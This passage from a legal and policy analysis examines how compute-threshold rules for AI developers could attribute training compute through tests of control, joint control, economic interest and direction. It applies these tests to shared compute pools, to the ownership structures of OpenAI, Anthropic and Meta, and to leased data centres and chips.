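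A supplier's right to stop the computing at any time and for any reason is stronger evidence of control than a limited right to stop it, especially if the customer can't get compute elsewhere. Even then, the British findings on Microsoft and OpenAI suggest that dependence on one supplier is better evidence of influence over a company than of who directed a particular training run.

The supplier does become a director if it uses the threat to decide what gets trained. One sign would be a contract that requires its approval for each large job, or a record of customers changing their training plans at its request. A supplier that only refuses dangerous work is a harder case, because it rules out some runs but the customer still chooses among the rest. Counting such refusals as direction would also give suppliers a reason to stop asking what their customers are doing, when a safety regulator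 would want them to ask.

Cutting off supply may come too late to affect attribution. At a steady rate, C passes 10^26 operations on day 49 of its 90-day run. If the pool company ends the contract on day 60, C has already performed about 1.24 × 10^26 operations, and it can continue elsewhere if it has saved the weights. A legislature could still make use of the pool company's power by requiring operators to identify large customers, keep records and suspend a run on a regulator's order, much as BIS places duties on operators. Such duties don't require attributing C's compute to the pool company.

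### Reserved, peak and average capacity

A common objection to tests based on use is that use changes daily. Shares and voting rights may stay the same for years, but an operator can move thousands of chips from one customer to another overnight. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers may share computing resources and that workloads may move between connected sites. A developer could therefore go from above a threshold to below it within days.

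How much this matters depends on how a rule measures capacity. Reserved capacity is what a contract entitles a customer to use. Peak capacity is the most the customer uses at any one time, and average capacity is its mean use over a stated period. Suppose C reserves 50,000 of the pool's 100,000 chips and takes spare ones when it can. It uses 90,000 chips for the first 30 days and 45,000 for the remaining 60. If a rule gave C a matching share of the pool's 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, C's share under each measure would be as follows.

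| Measure | C's chips | Compute attributed to C (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 50,000 | 1.56 × 10^26 |
| Peak | 90,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Average over 90 days | 60,000 | 1.87 × 10^26 |

Only the average matches the computing C did. The peak overstates it by half, and it can overstate other developers' computing too. If A and B split the remaining chips three to one throughout, A's use would rise to 41,250 chips for the last 60 days. A peak measure would then credit A with 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold, although A's average share would still be 30% and its run would still have taken 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

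An average depends on the period it covers. If C used no chips for the rest of the year, its annual average would be under 15,000 chips, which is below a capacity threshold of 20,000 even though the run used 90,000 at its peak. The number of operations in the run is the same over any period that contains the whole run, which is a good reason to prefer counting operations wherever the threshold is in FLOP.

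Reserved capacity is a useful measure because both parties know it before training starts. It is also becoming easier to find. According to Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026), contracts are moving towards reservations of chip capacity, partly because lenders want dependable income from the chips they finance. But reserved capacity excludes spare capacity bought at short notice, and it includes chips that the customer leaves idle or uses to answer users' queries. The export rule is closer to a reserved or peak measure than to an average. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule's trigger as "accessible computing power", so a customer's right to use chips may count even while the chips are idle.

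The measures work best at different times. Before a run, a developer could multiply its reserved chips by their speed, expected utilisation and planned duration, and treat itself as covered if the result exceeds the threshold. C's reservation alone gives 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, so C would know its status on the first day. During the run, it would update the estimate only if it obtained more chips or extended the schedule. Afterwards, the count of operations would replace the estimate. The regulator can confirm the chip-hours from the operator's logs, but it might need the developer's own records to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving one.

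## When several developers control a pool together

A direction test works well when the developers that share a pool choose their training runs separately. They may still have to agree on other things first, such as how many chips each of them gets next year. If two developers must both agree before the pool company can act, they have joint control, because each can block the other. Some legal systems require a legal right of veto to prove joint control, while others accept that companies can sometimes control a business together just by coordinating what they do.

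Developers already enter ventures that could raise the question of joint control. École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) reports that the French developer Mistral AI formed a company with a chip designer, an Emirati investment fund and France's national investment bank to build a large AI campus near Paris.

### Vetoes in EU merger law

The EU reviews mergers and joint ventures that could permanently change a market. In its Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, the European Commission (2008) explains when it regards two companies as jointly controlling a third. Each must have "decisive influence", which normally means the power to block decisions about the third company's commercial strategy. Since either can cause a deadlock, the two have to cooperate.

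Joint control is clearest when a company has two shareholders with equal votes. If one of them also had a casting vote, it would normally have sole control, unless it could use that vote only in rare circumstances, such as after several rounds of arbitration.

Shareholders with unequal votes can also have joint control if each has a veto. The veto may come from a contract or from a rule that decisions need more than a simple majority. It has to cover strategic matters, typically the budget, the business plan, major investments or the appointment of senior managers. A veto over one of these can be enough, even if the holder never uses it. A veto over winding up the company or changing its capital does not count, because investors commonly need it to protect their money. A veto over a business plan that contains only general aims is weak evidence of joint control, as is a veto that applies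 only to enormous investments.

If no shareholder has a veto, the Commission looks at whether the same shareholders will always form the majority. Three shareholders who each hold a third of the votes do not have joint control under simple majority voting, because any two can outvote the third and the winning pair can change from one decision to the next.

Two parts of this law would need to change in a compute rule. The first is its focus on lasting control. The Commission has accepted contracts of eight years or more as long enough to transfer control, but not a three-year contract. It also generally disregards a start-up period of joint control of up to a year if a binding agreement will then give one shareholder sole control. A developer could complete four consecutive 90-day training runs in that year.

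The second is a condition for newly created joint ventures, which must be "full-function", meaning able to do business in the market independently of their parents. The Commission usually counts it in a venture's favor if more than half of its sales go to outsiders. According to Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission approved creation of OpenAI OpCo and SoftBank Group Corp. joint* (2026), SB OAI Japan, a joint venture of OpenAI and SoftBank, qualified as full-function. SoftBank Group (2025) describes its business as selling packaged AI to Japanese companies, so it is not a compute pool. If all customers of the example pool pay the same price, 60% of its revenue comes from Developer C, an outsider, so it would probably qualify. A compute rule should drop this condition, because a new pool that sold all its capacity to A and B would probably not qualify, although it could train just as large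 a model.

### Unanimous consent in accounting

Accountants use a narrower concept. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 11 Joint Arrangements* (IFRS 11) sets out how companies report their interests in businesses they run together. It requires joint control to come from a contract, and joint control exists only when decisions about the "relevant activities" need the unanimous consent of the parties that share control. The relevant activities are those that significantly affect the arrangement's returns.

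Parties can have joint control even if their contract does not mention it. If two parties have 50% of the votes each and their contract requires 51% for a decision, they have joint control because neither can reach 51% alone. An arbitration clause does not rule out joint control, even though an arbitrator might settle the parties' disagreements.

With three parties, joint control depends on how many combinations can reach the required vote. In one of the standard's examples, the parties have 50%, 30% and 20%, and decisions need 75%. Only the first two can reach 75% together, so they have joint control and the third does not. In another example, the parties have 50%, 25% and 25%. The largest party can reach 75% with either of the others, so there is no joint control unless the contract names the parties that must agree.

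EU merger law would treat the second case differently. Only the party with 50% can block a decision, a position the Commission calls "negative sole control". The Commission regards that party as having the same level of influence as a shareholder with joint control. The accounting standard covers how to report shared assets and profits, so it can leave a party with sole blocking power to other standards. A compute rule that covered only "joint control" might miss that party.

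### The equivalent decisions in a compute pool

Neither list of important decisions fits a compute pool exactly, because a compute rule is about who can train a large model. The table below lists suggested equivalents.

| Decision about the pool | Nearest equivalent in merger law | Should a veto count? |
|---|---|---|
| How much capacity each developer receives | Business plan | Yes |
| Whether a large training run may start | New product lines | Yes |
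| Who manages the operator and sets job priorities | Appointment of senior managers | Yes |
| How much to spend on chips and power | Budget | Yes, if it limits the size of training runs |
| Which chips and network equipment to buy | Choice of technology | Only if some developers could not use the alternatives |
| Whether to sell the pool or wind up the company | Investor protection | No |

How the last row applies depends on what is being sold. A veto over selling the whole company protects an investor's money, but one over selling half of the chips can determine whether another developer has enough for its next training run.

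A developer that can veto allocation shares control of the pool, but each run still belongs to whoever chose the workload. Joint control is therefore most useful for assigning duties that apply to the pool itself, such as registering it.

### Acting in concert

Parties act in concert when they coordinate their separate rights so that together they have the power of a single larger holder. The clearest proof is a document, such as one that transfers shareholders' votes to a holding company they jointly control, or a pooling agreement in which they promise to vote the same way.

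The Commission accepts that shareholders can also have joint control without such a document, but only "very exceptionally". Together they must hold a majority of the votes, and their common interests must be so strong that they would not vote against each other. One sign of such interests is that each shareholder contributes something the business cannot do without. Suppose A had the only software that could run one training job across all the pool's chips, and D was the only source of money for new chips. Each could then obstruct the business without a written veto, so they would have to agree on strategy.

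Other evidence is weaker. Buying shares as part of a common plan makes later cooperation more likely but does not prove it. Investors in the same pool do not jointly control it merely because they all want a good return. Joint control through common interests becomes less likely as the number of parties grows.

Accountants do not accept an informal understanding. The accounting firm BDO (2024) explains that, under New Zealand's version of IFRS 11, the parties must have a contract that binds them to vote together. An accountant may consider which shareholders attended past meetings, but not whether they voted the same way.

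Similar voting records can be misleading evidence of coordination, because most proposals at a well-run company are uncontroversial and independent shareholders will usually agree on them. If two shareholders each approve 95% of proposals and decide independently, they will vote alike 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. A regulator that treated 90% agreement as proof of coordination would find coordination almost everywhere.

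Votes are more revealing when they go against a party's own interest. Developers that share a pool compete for its chips, so their interests conflict whenever the company allocates capacity. If B repeatedly voted to give A priority even though this delayed B's own training, a regulator would have reason to ask what B received in return. The regulator might find the answer in messages exchanged before the vote or a payment made afterwards.

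A rule limited to written vetoes would reward developers for leaving their agreements unwritten, which is a reason to accept conduct as proof. But if conduct counts, a developer may not know whether its cooperation with a partner has gone far enough to qualify. EU merger law deals with this by using different tests for different questions. Under the Notice, which the European Commission (2021) later republished, common interests alone can give shareholders joint control for the purpose of deciding whether a merger has taken place. But the law excludes that kind of joint control from the calculation of a group's turnover, which is used to decide whether a deal is large enough for EU review. The Commission says this calculation needs precise criteria so that companies and authorities can readily check the result.

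A compute threshold is more like the turnover calculation, because developers have to work out their totals before training. They can check their own files for a legal veto or a binding agreement. Coordinated conduct is better left to the regulator, whose finding would apply only to later runs.

### The example pool under different majorities

In the example pool company, Developer A has 45% of the votes, Developer B has 15% and Fund D has 40%. Suppose the shareholders have no pooling agreement and vote on how to allocate the chips. Suppose also that this is the most important decision under both merger law and accounting rules.

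With simple majority voting, any two of the three shareholders can outvote the third. Nobody can block a decision alone, so nobody has joint control.

Now suppose the shareholders' agreement requires 75% for an allocation. Without A, the others have 55%, and without D they have 60%, so A and D can each block. Without B, the others still have 85%, so B cannot. A and D therefore jointly control the pool without B, even though B holds half of the economic interest. More generally, a party can block whenever the others' combined votes fall short of the required percentage.

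| Votes needed | Who can block | EU merger law | IFRS 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Nobody | No control | No joint control |
| 60% | A | Negative sole control by A | No joint control |
| 75% | A and D | Joint control by A and D | Joint control by A and D |
| 90% | A, B and D | Joint control by all three | Joint control by all three |

The 60% row is awkward for a drafter. A can block any allocation, as it can at 75%, but it shares control with no one because either B or D can give it the support it needs. A rule for compute pools should therefore cover any developer that can block the listed decisions, whether or not another developer can also block them.

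A pooling agreement can change the result without changing the required majority. If A and B promised to settle their position together before every vote, their combined 60% would give them joint control under simple majority voting, and D would be powerless despite its 40%.

With a 75% requirement and no such agreement, A is the only developer with joint control, because D is a fund. A rule covering pools that "two or more developers" jointly control would therefore exclude A, while a rule covering any developer that has joint control with anyone would include it. The second wording is safer, because the owners of real data centres are often not developers. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission approved joint venture by Khazna and Eni without conditions* (2026) records that in August 2026 the Commission approved a data centre joint venture between Khazna, an operator from Abu Dhabi,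 and the Italian energy company Eni.

D might also sell its shares to another developer. The number of vetoes would stay the same, but two developers with competing plans for the chips would now jointly control the pool. In EU merger law, replacing one joint controller with another can require a new review, because the new owner may have different aims and the remaining owner may change its behaviour in response. The Commission gives the example of a competitor of the joint venture replacing a financial investor. A compute rule should also require a new assessment when a joint controller leaves or joins.

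### Counting a jointly controlled pool

Once a regulator knows who has joint control, it has to decide how much compute to attribute to each party. It could attribute the whole pool to every joint controller, divide the pool among the parties, or count it once for the joint controllers as a group. The results for A under the 75% rule are as follows.

| Method | Compute attributed (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
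|---|---|---|
| Whole pool to A | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Equal shares for A and D | 1.56 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A's share of the votes, 45% | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A's share of the use, 30% | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
| A's share of the economic interest, 20% | 6.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Once, to A and D as a group | 3.1 × 10^26 for the group | Yes, for the group |

A's result varies by a factor of five across the rows, even though the facts are the same in each. For a developer this close to the threshold, the counting method matters as much as the test of control.

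EU merger law divides the turnover of a jointly controlled company equally among its controllers, whatever their votes or investments. This rule is easy to apply because a regulator only needs to know the number of controllers. But it gives A and D the same figure even though D trained nothing, and each additional controller would lower A's share. With four controllers, A's share would be 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

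Under the EU method, the amount a company counts also changes abruptly with the type of control. A company that solely controls another through a majority of its votes counts all of the other company's turnover, but one that is merely the only company able to block decisions usually counts none. In the example, A can block allocation whether it requires 60% or 75% of the votes, but A would count none of the pool at 60% and half of it at 75%.

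Accounting comes closer to dividing a pool by actual shares. When the parties to a joint arrangement have direct rights to its assets and obligations for its debts, each records its own share of them. But it can be unclear which share to use. In 2015, the committee that interprets the international standards considered a case where the parties had to buy percentages of the output that differed from their percentages of ownership. It concluded that if the contract does not specify how to divide the assets and costs, the accountant must find out why the percentages differ and then use judgement. The committee also asked what period to use when measuring a share of output that varies, but declined to write further guidance. The example pool has the same problem, because B owns half of the value but uses only a tenth of the capacity.

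Counting the pool once for the group avoids having to choose each developer's share, but it can understate the compute directed by a developer that belongs to several groups. Suppose A shares one pool with D and another with a different partner, and directs every run in both. If each pool supplies 8 × 10^25 FLOP, neither group exceeds 10^26, although A has directed 1.6 × 10^26 in total. Merging the two groups would count A's full total but would make A's partners responsible for each other's pools, even if they had no dealings with each other.

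### Thresholds and caps

If a regulator attributed all of the example pool's compute to both A and D, their totals would add up to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice what the chips actually performed. With three joint controllers, the sum would be 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The harm from this double counting depends on what the total is used for.

Under a threshold, joint control only means that more parties have duties, as in merger notification. That may be a nuisance for D, but it doesn't reduce the compute available to anyone else.

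A cap limits how much compute a developer, or a whole country, may use. If each developer could use no more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, full counting would put A over its limit although A had used less than half of it. Under a national cap of 10^27 FLOP, a pool with three joint controllers would count for 93% of the allowance while using 31% of it. The shares counted under a cap should therefore add up to the total the chips performed. Dividing that total by use is the natural choice, because a developer with unused voting rights has not consumed any compute.

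Dividing a pool's compute among its developers can leave each of them under a threshold that their joint training run exceeds. Suppose four developers own a pool equally, each has a veto, and they use all 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train one model together. Each developer's share is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so none of them passes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though the model took more than three times that amount. A rule with a per-developer threshold should count a joint run once, at its full size, and assign duties to every developer that helped decide on it. For separate runs in the same pool, it is enough to divide the compute according to how much each developer uses.

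### Who has to act

The *Form for the notification of a concentration*, from Italy's competition authority (AGCM), states that each company acquiring joint control in a merger has its own duty to notify, though the companies may file together. A compute rule could take the same approach to registering a pool. One complete filing would satisfy the duty for every joint controller, but if nobody filed, each would be in breach, and none could excuse itself by blaming a partner.

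A developer with joint control may be unable to carry out more demanding duties alone. A can veto an allocation, but it needs D's agreement to order the pool company to do anything. If the law required A to produce the operator's logs and D refused to release them, A could be liable for failing to do something it had no power to do. A legislature could place record-keeping duties directly on the pool company, or require shareholders' agreements to give every joint controller access to the logs.

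Duties not to do something are easier to place on a joint controller. If a regulator forbade allocations to customers that had not identified themselves, A and D could each comply by voting against those allocations.

In a joint run, the duties to test the model and manage its risks should fall on every developer that chose the workload or keeps a copy of the weights. The EU's guidelines usually place these duties on a consortium's coordinator instead. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting the developers appoint one member to do the work while keeping all of them liable if it does not. Shared liability would also guard against the developers appointing the member with the least money to carry the penalties.

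## How votes, money and use of chips diverge in AI companies

The tests give different answers for the example pool because its votes, money and chip use belong to different parties. A defender of simple voting tests could object that the example is contrived, since whoever pays for a real business usually controls it and decides what it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and some of the data centres they use provide evidence on that point. The tests determine which outside parties count as controlling a developer, and therefore whose revenue or compute a rule might add to the developer's own. They also determine which developer a data centre's compute belongs to.

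### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a company called OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to ForkLog's *Microsoft Retains 27% Stake in OpenAI's New Structure*, the foundation owned 26% of the company and can appoint its board of directors. The foundation's control comes from this right to appoint directors, which is separate from its stake. A shareholder with 26% could not normally choose a whole board, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all holders now own the same type of stock.

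Microsoft left the reorganisation with roughly 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the foundation. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft's share was 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, and that Microsoft did not explain the decline. Microsoft may not have sold any shares, since issuing new shares to others also dilutes existing shareholders. On these rounded figures, a rule with a 25% economic threshold would have counted Microsoft as a controller in June but not in September.

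The foundation's present percentage is harder to establish. If dilution reduced its stake in the same proportion as Microsoft's, 26% would have become about 23%. But the foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price exceeds a set level. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires after 15 years, the more shares the foundation gets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. Including those rights would have raised a 26% stake to about 30%. Whether the foundation passes a 25% economic test today could therefore depend on whether the drafter counts such rights. It passes a voting test either way, because it appoints the board.

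Microsoft's shares also account for only a small part of what it earns from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reports that the company received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. Some of this was payment for cloud services, and OpenAI had agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of them. The rest was a share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports put at 20%. Neither company has confirmed that percentage, and Microsoft has not said how much of the $10 billion came from each source. According to Infobae, the revenue-share payments will continue until 2030, up to a cap, under an April 2026 agreement.

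A share of revenue can be worth far more than a share of profit. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of revenue and $35 billion of other costs, and pays 20% of its revenue to an investor that also owns 24% of its shares. The investor receives $10 billion under the contract, which leaves the developer with a profit of $5 billion. The investor's 24% share of that profit is $1.2 billion. An economic test based only on shares would leave out most of the investor's gain.

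None of this gives Microsoft the power to choose what OpenAI trains. The British merger review found in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, and OpenAI's large cloud purchases would support a similar finding now. But OpenAI can use other cloud companies, and it has some leverage over Microsoft because it supplies 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

### Anthropic

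Anthropic separates control from money more completely than OpenAI does. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of stock, which its SEC filing describes (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

| Class | Held by | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
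| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Founders, public investors and others | One per share | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Full |

The trust is a body of independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created it to balance the interests of shareholders against those of people affected by the company's work. Even without considering money or chips, two voting tests can identify different controllers. A rule that counts directors would identify the trust as Anthropic's controller, while one that counts votes on general matters would identify Founder LLC. The American banking statute would cover both because it has separate tests for directors and voting shares.

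Founder LLC's control depends on the founders agreeing. Each founder has one vote in the LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so none of the seven controls it alone. If they cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, as The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports what happens if the LLC has only two founders left, or fewer, and stays that way for 90 days. A transition of 450 days then starts, and at its end Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing.

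Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting Anthropic's founders overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. A compute rule would therefore need to reassess who controls Anthropic after founders leave as well as after share sales.

Anthropic also added the founder share late. It published seven drafts of its filing, and The Legal 500 notes that the first had no such share. Under that draft, a voting test would have identified only the trust as a controller. Anthropic made Founder LLC a second controller by amending the document, which did not require changing who planned its training runs.

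The founders' economic interest is much smaller than their voting interest. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) relays a post on X that puts their combined stake at 12.6%. The individual holdings listed by Financial Express add up to about 1.68 billion shares, which agrees with that figure. Those shares give each founder about 1.6% of the votes. With the LLC's 50.1%, the seven founders have about 61% of the votes on general matters.

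Amazon and Google, which rent chips to Anthropic and compete with it, hold the largest economic interests in the company. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Both stakes are entirely in non-voting Class N stock, which a voting test would not count. An earlier version of the filing, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, gave Amazon 14.7% of the company and 33.9% of Class N, which implies that Class N made up about 43% of Anthropic's equity.

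Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more shares, but only while its stake is no higher than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%, close to a 25% threshold. Under a rule that added different investors' stakes together, as American sanctions law does, the total would exceed 25% even without conversion. Adding them makes little sense here, because Amazon and Google are rivals and there is no sign in Lichtenberg's figures that they act in concert.

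If a holder of Class N stock sold it to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock would generally turn into voting Class A stock. Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the votes because its share is fixed, so the buyer's votes would dilute only the other Class A holders.

Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic matter more for an influence test than their stakes in it. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 (roughly $16.5 billion a year) and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 (roughly $11 billion a year), whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud companies also resell Anthropic's models, and sales through their marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of competitors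 they have invested in.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, while Mowshowitz estimates its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably cover different kinds of contract. Either is large enough to make a supplier's decisions important to Anthropic.

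A regulator could plausibly find that Amazon and Google have material influence over Anthropic. The British merger authority found no merger it could review in Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, as Vaithyanathan notes, but it decided this before the spending commitments of 2026. Under a rule that adds up the compute of all affiliates, a finding of material influence would have the odd effect of including in Anthropic's total the runs that produce Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models, which compete with Anthropic's own.

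### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has 60.6% of its votes (Rijo 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*), so he meets every voting threshold discussed so far. His share of the equity is far smaller, because Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one.

The voting figure is enough to work out the smallest stake he could have. If he owned all of the Class B shares and no Class A shares, and these made up a fraction e of the company, then

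10e ÷ (10e + 1 − e) = 0.606,

which gives e ≈ 0.133, or about 13%. If other people own some of the Class B shares, he needs a somewhat larger stake to reach the same vote. An economic test at 25% would probably miss him, and one at 50% certainly would, since nobody with half of the equity in shares like these would have as few as 61% of the votes unless most of his shares were the ordinary kind.

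A Meta plan to give shareholders one new non-voting Class C share for each share they hold could widen the gap between Zuckerberg's votes and his economic interest. Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*, citing Bloomberg, reports that he could sell 20% of his new shares immediately, while the rest would be subject to restrictions. That sale would reduce his economic interest from 13.3% to 12%, and selling all his Class C shares would reduce it to about 6.7%. He would keep 60.6% of the votes in either case. Meta also wants to sell Class C shares to pay for AI investment, which would further reduce his economic percentage without affecting his votes.

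Shareholders, including California's teachers' pension fund, have sued in Delaware to stop Meta's plan to issue Class C shares. Meta agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues, and the trial is due to start on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. The plan was still suspended in early December 2026.

If Zuckerberg also controlled a private AI laboratory, California's wording would make it and Meta affiliates because they would be under common control. An economic test might miss the connection entirely. This issue arises when one person holds control, but not with the trust or the foundation.

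### How a special-purpose company finances a data centre

A developer that needs a new data centre can pay for it directly or rent it from a special-purpose company that owns the site. Renting this way divides the rights to the site among an owner, lenders, a tenant and a guarantor. Meta used this arrangement for Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana that Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* describes as Meta's largest data centre project.

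In October 2025 Meta formed a $27 billion joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The investment blog findvalue23 reports in *Study* that the partners own a company called Beignet, which owns Laidley, the company that will own the finished campus.

Blue Owl contributed around $7 billion in cash to the venture, which made a one-time payment of $3 billion to Meta, Verdict reports. Part of Blue Owl's funding is debt that investors such as PIMCO bought. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the venture's bonds. These bondholders have no shares in the campus and depend mainly on Meta's rent for repayment.

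Meta will lease all of the facilities once they are built. Meta says the initial term is four years, with options to extend. The findvalue23 account describes five four-year terms starting in June 2029 and treats all 20 years as a commitment. Meta's own description is better evidence, and under it Meta can leave after the first term.

That freedom is a risk for the investors, because a campus of this size might have few other possible tenants. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it pays the venture any shortfall between the guaranteed value and what the campus is then worth, up to a cap. Suppose, with invented figures, that the guaranteed value is $20 billion, the campus is worth $14 billion, and the cap is $5 billion. Meta pays $5 billion of the $6 billion shortfall, and the investors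 lose the remaining $1 billion. According to findvalue23, Meta also covers construction costs beyond 105% of the budget.

The venture's debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Meta's 20% stake, its guarantee and its promise to cover overruns look like significant exposure under the rules for variable interest entities, so Meta probably concluded that it fails the other half of the test, which is power over the venture. A regulator that relied on Meta's accounts would treat the campus as someone else's, although Meta operates it and will be its only tenant.

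The economic test gives a similar result. Blue Owl's funds, which do not train models, hold 80% of the venture, and Meta holds 20%. If the rule counted only developers with at least a 25% stake, the campus would count towards no developer's total. A direction test would attribute every run there to Meta, provided that Meta chooses the workloads. The venture's voting terms are less clear, but a test that assumed votes follow ownership would also identify Blue Owl's funds as the controlling party.

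Hyperion also shows why a rule for compute pools should cover the chips specifically. The lease terms that Meta describes concern the campus's facilities, and a tenant can install its own chips in a rented building. If Meta does so, different companies will own the campus and the chips.

### Leased chips and the Stargate venture

Other special-purpose companies own the chips themselves. Anthropic leases chips from one such company, which bought them from Google, as *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, works out from four other companies' filings. The special-purpose company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, a chip designer, guarantees $29 billion of it.

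Broadcom could therefore lose more on these chips than many shareholders could, even if it owns no part of the company that holds them. It also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the time of the listing, so it benefits if Anthropic succeeds. An economic test that counted guarantees at their full amount might attribute the chips to Broadcom. If the test counted only shares, the result would depend on who owns the leasing company. A direction test would attribute any training on the chips to Anthropic if Anthropic chooses the runs, regardless of guarantees or shares.

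A guarantee might give Broadcom some influence over the leasing company, particularly if the contract lets Broadcom approve a new tenant. But a guarantor usually gains real power over the asset only after a default. Broadcom's position is closer to Fund D's in the example pool than to Developer A's, except that Fund D has votes.

The company through which xAI, Elon Musk's laboratory, leases chips may work in much the same way, but its owners, debts and guarantees remain unconfirmed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. A voting test would now trace xAI's own rights in any pool to SpaceX, but it would reach the leasing company only if SpaceX or xAI also had enough votes there.

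Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, is harder still to classify. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* values the project at $500 billion but does not give the partners' shares, votes or vetoes. Stargate's sites may not all have the same owner, so the classification may differ by site.

OpenAI's prospectus might settle some of this. The company confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Until the ownership terms are public, outsiders can reasonably guess that OpenAI will use much of the capacity, but they cannot apply a voting or economic test.

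### Renting from a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. This is the clearest case of a developer using a competitor's chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but saw 80-fold annualised growth in the first quarter, which left it severely short of compute. xAI continued to use a separate data centre, Colossus 2.

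A voting or economic test applied to the owner would attribute Colossus 1 to SpaceX, and so to the group that includes xAI. A direction test would attribute any training there to Anthropic. The choice is between two frontier developers, whereas in the Hyperion case the alternative to Meta is an investment fund. A regulator that used ownership would count the compute Anthropic used for training at Colossus 1 toward xAI's total.

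The amount of training compute depends on how Anthropic uses the chips. If all 220,000 had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and ran at 40% utilisation, they would perform 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A training run that used the whole site would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days and reach 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If Anthropic used the chips only for inference (answering users' queries), the training compute would be zero.

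Accounts conflict on how Anthropic uses Colossus 1. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the capacity as serving both training and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses it for inference, and that the mix of chip types made the site unsuitable for training xAI's model, Grok. The second account is somewhat more persuasive because it gives a technical reason, but a site poorly suited to one very large training run could still handle smaller ones.

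SpaceX may also have kept some power over its tenant, Anthropic. Musk has said publicly that SpaceX reserves the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, observes that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. If the contract contains a right that broad, it strengthens the case that SpaceX can influence Anthropic. But Musk's statement doesn't establish what the contract contains, and taking back the chips would not let him choose Anthropic's next model.

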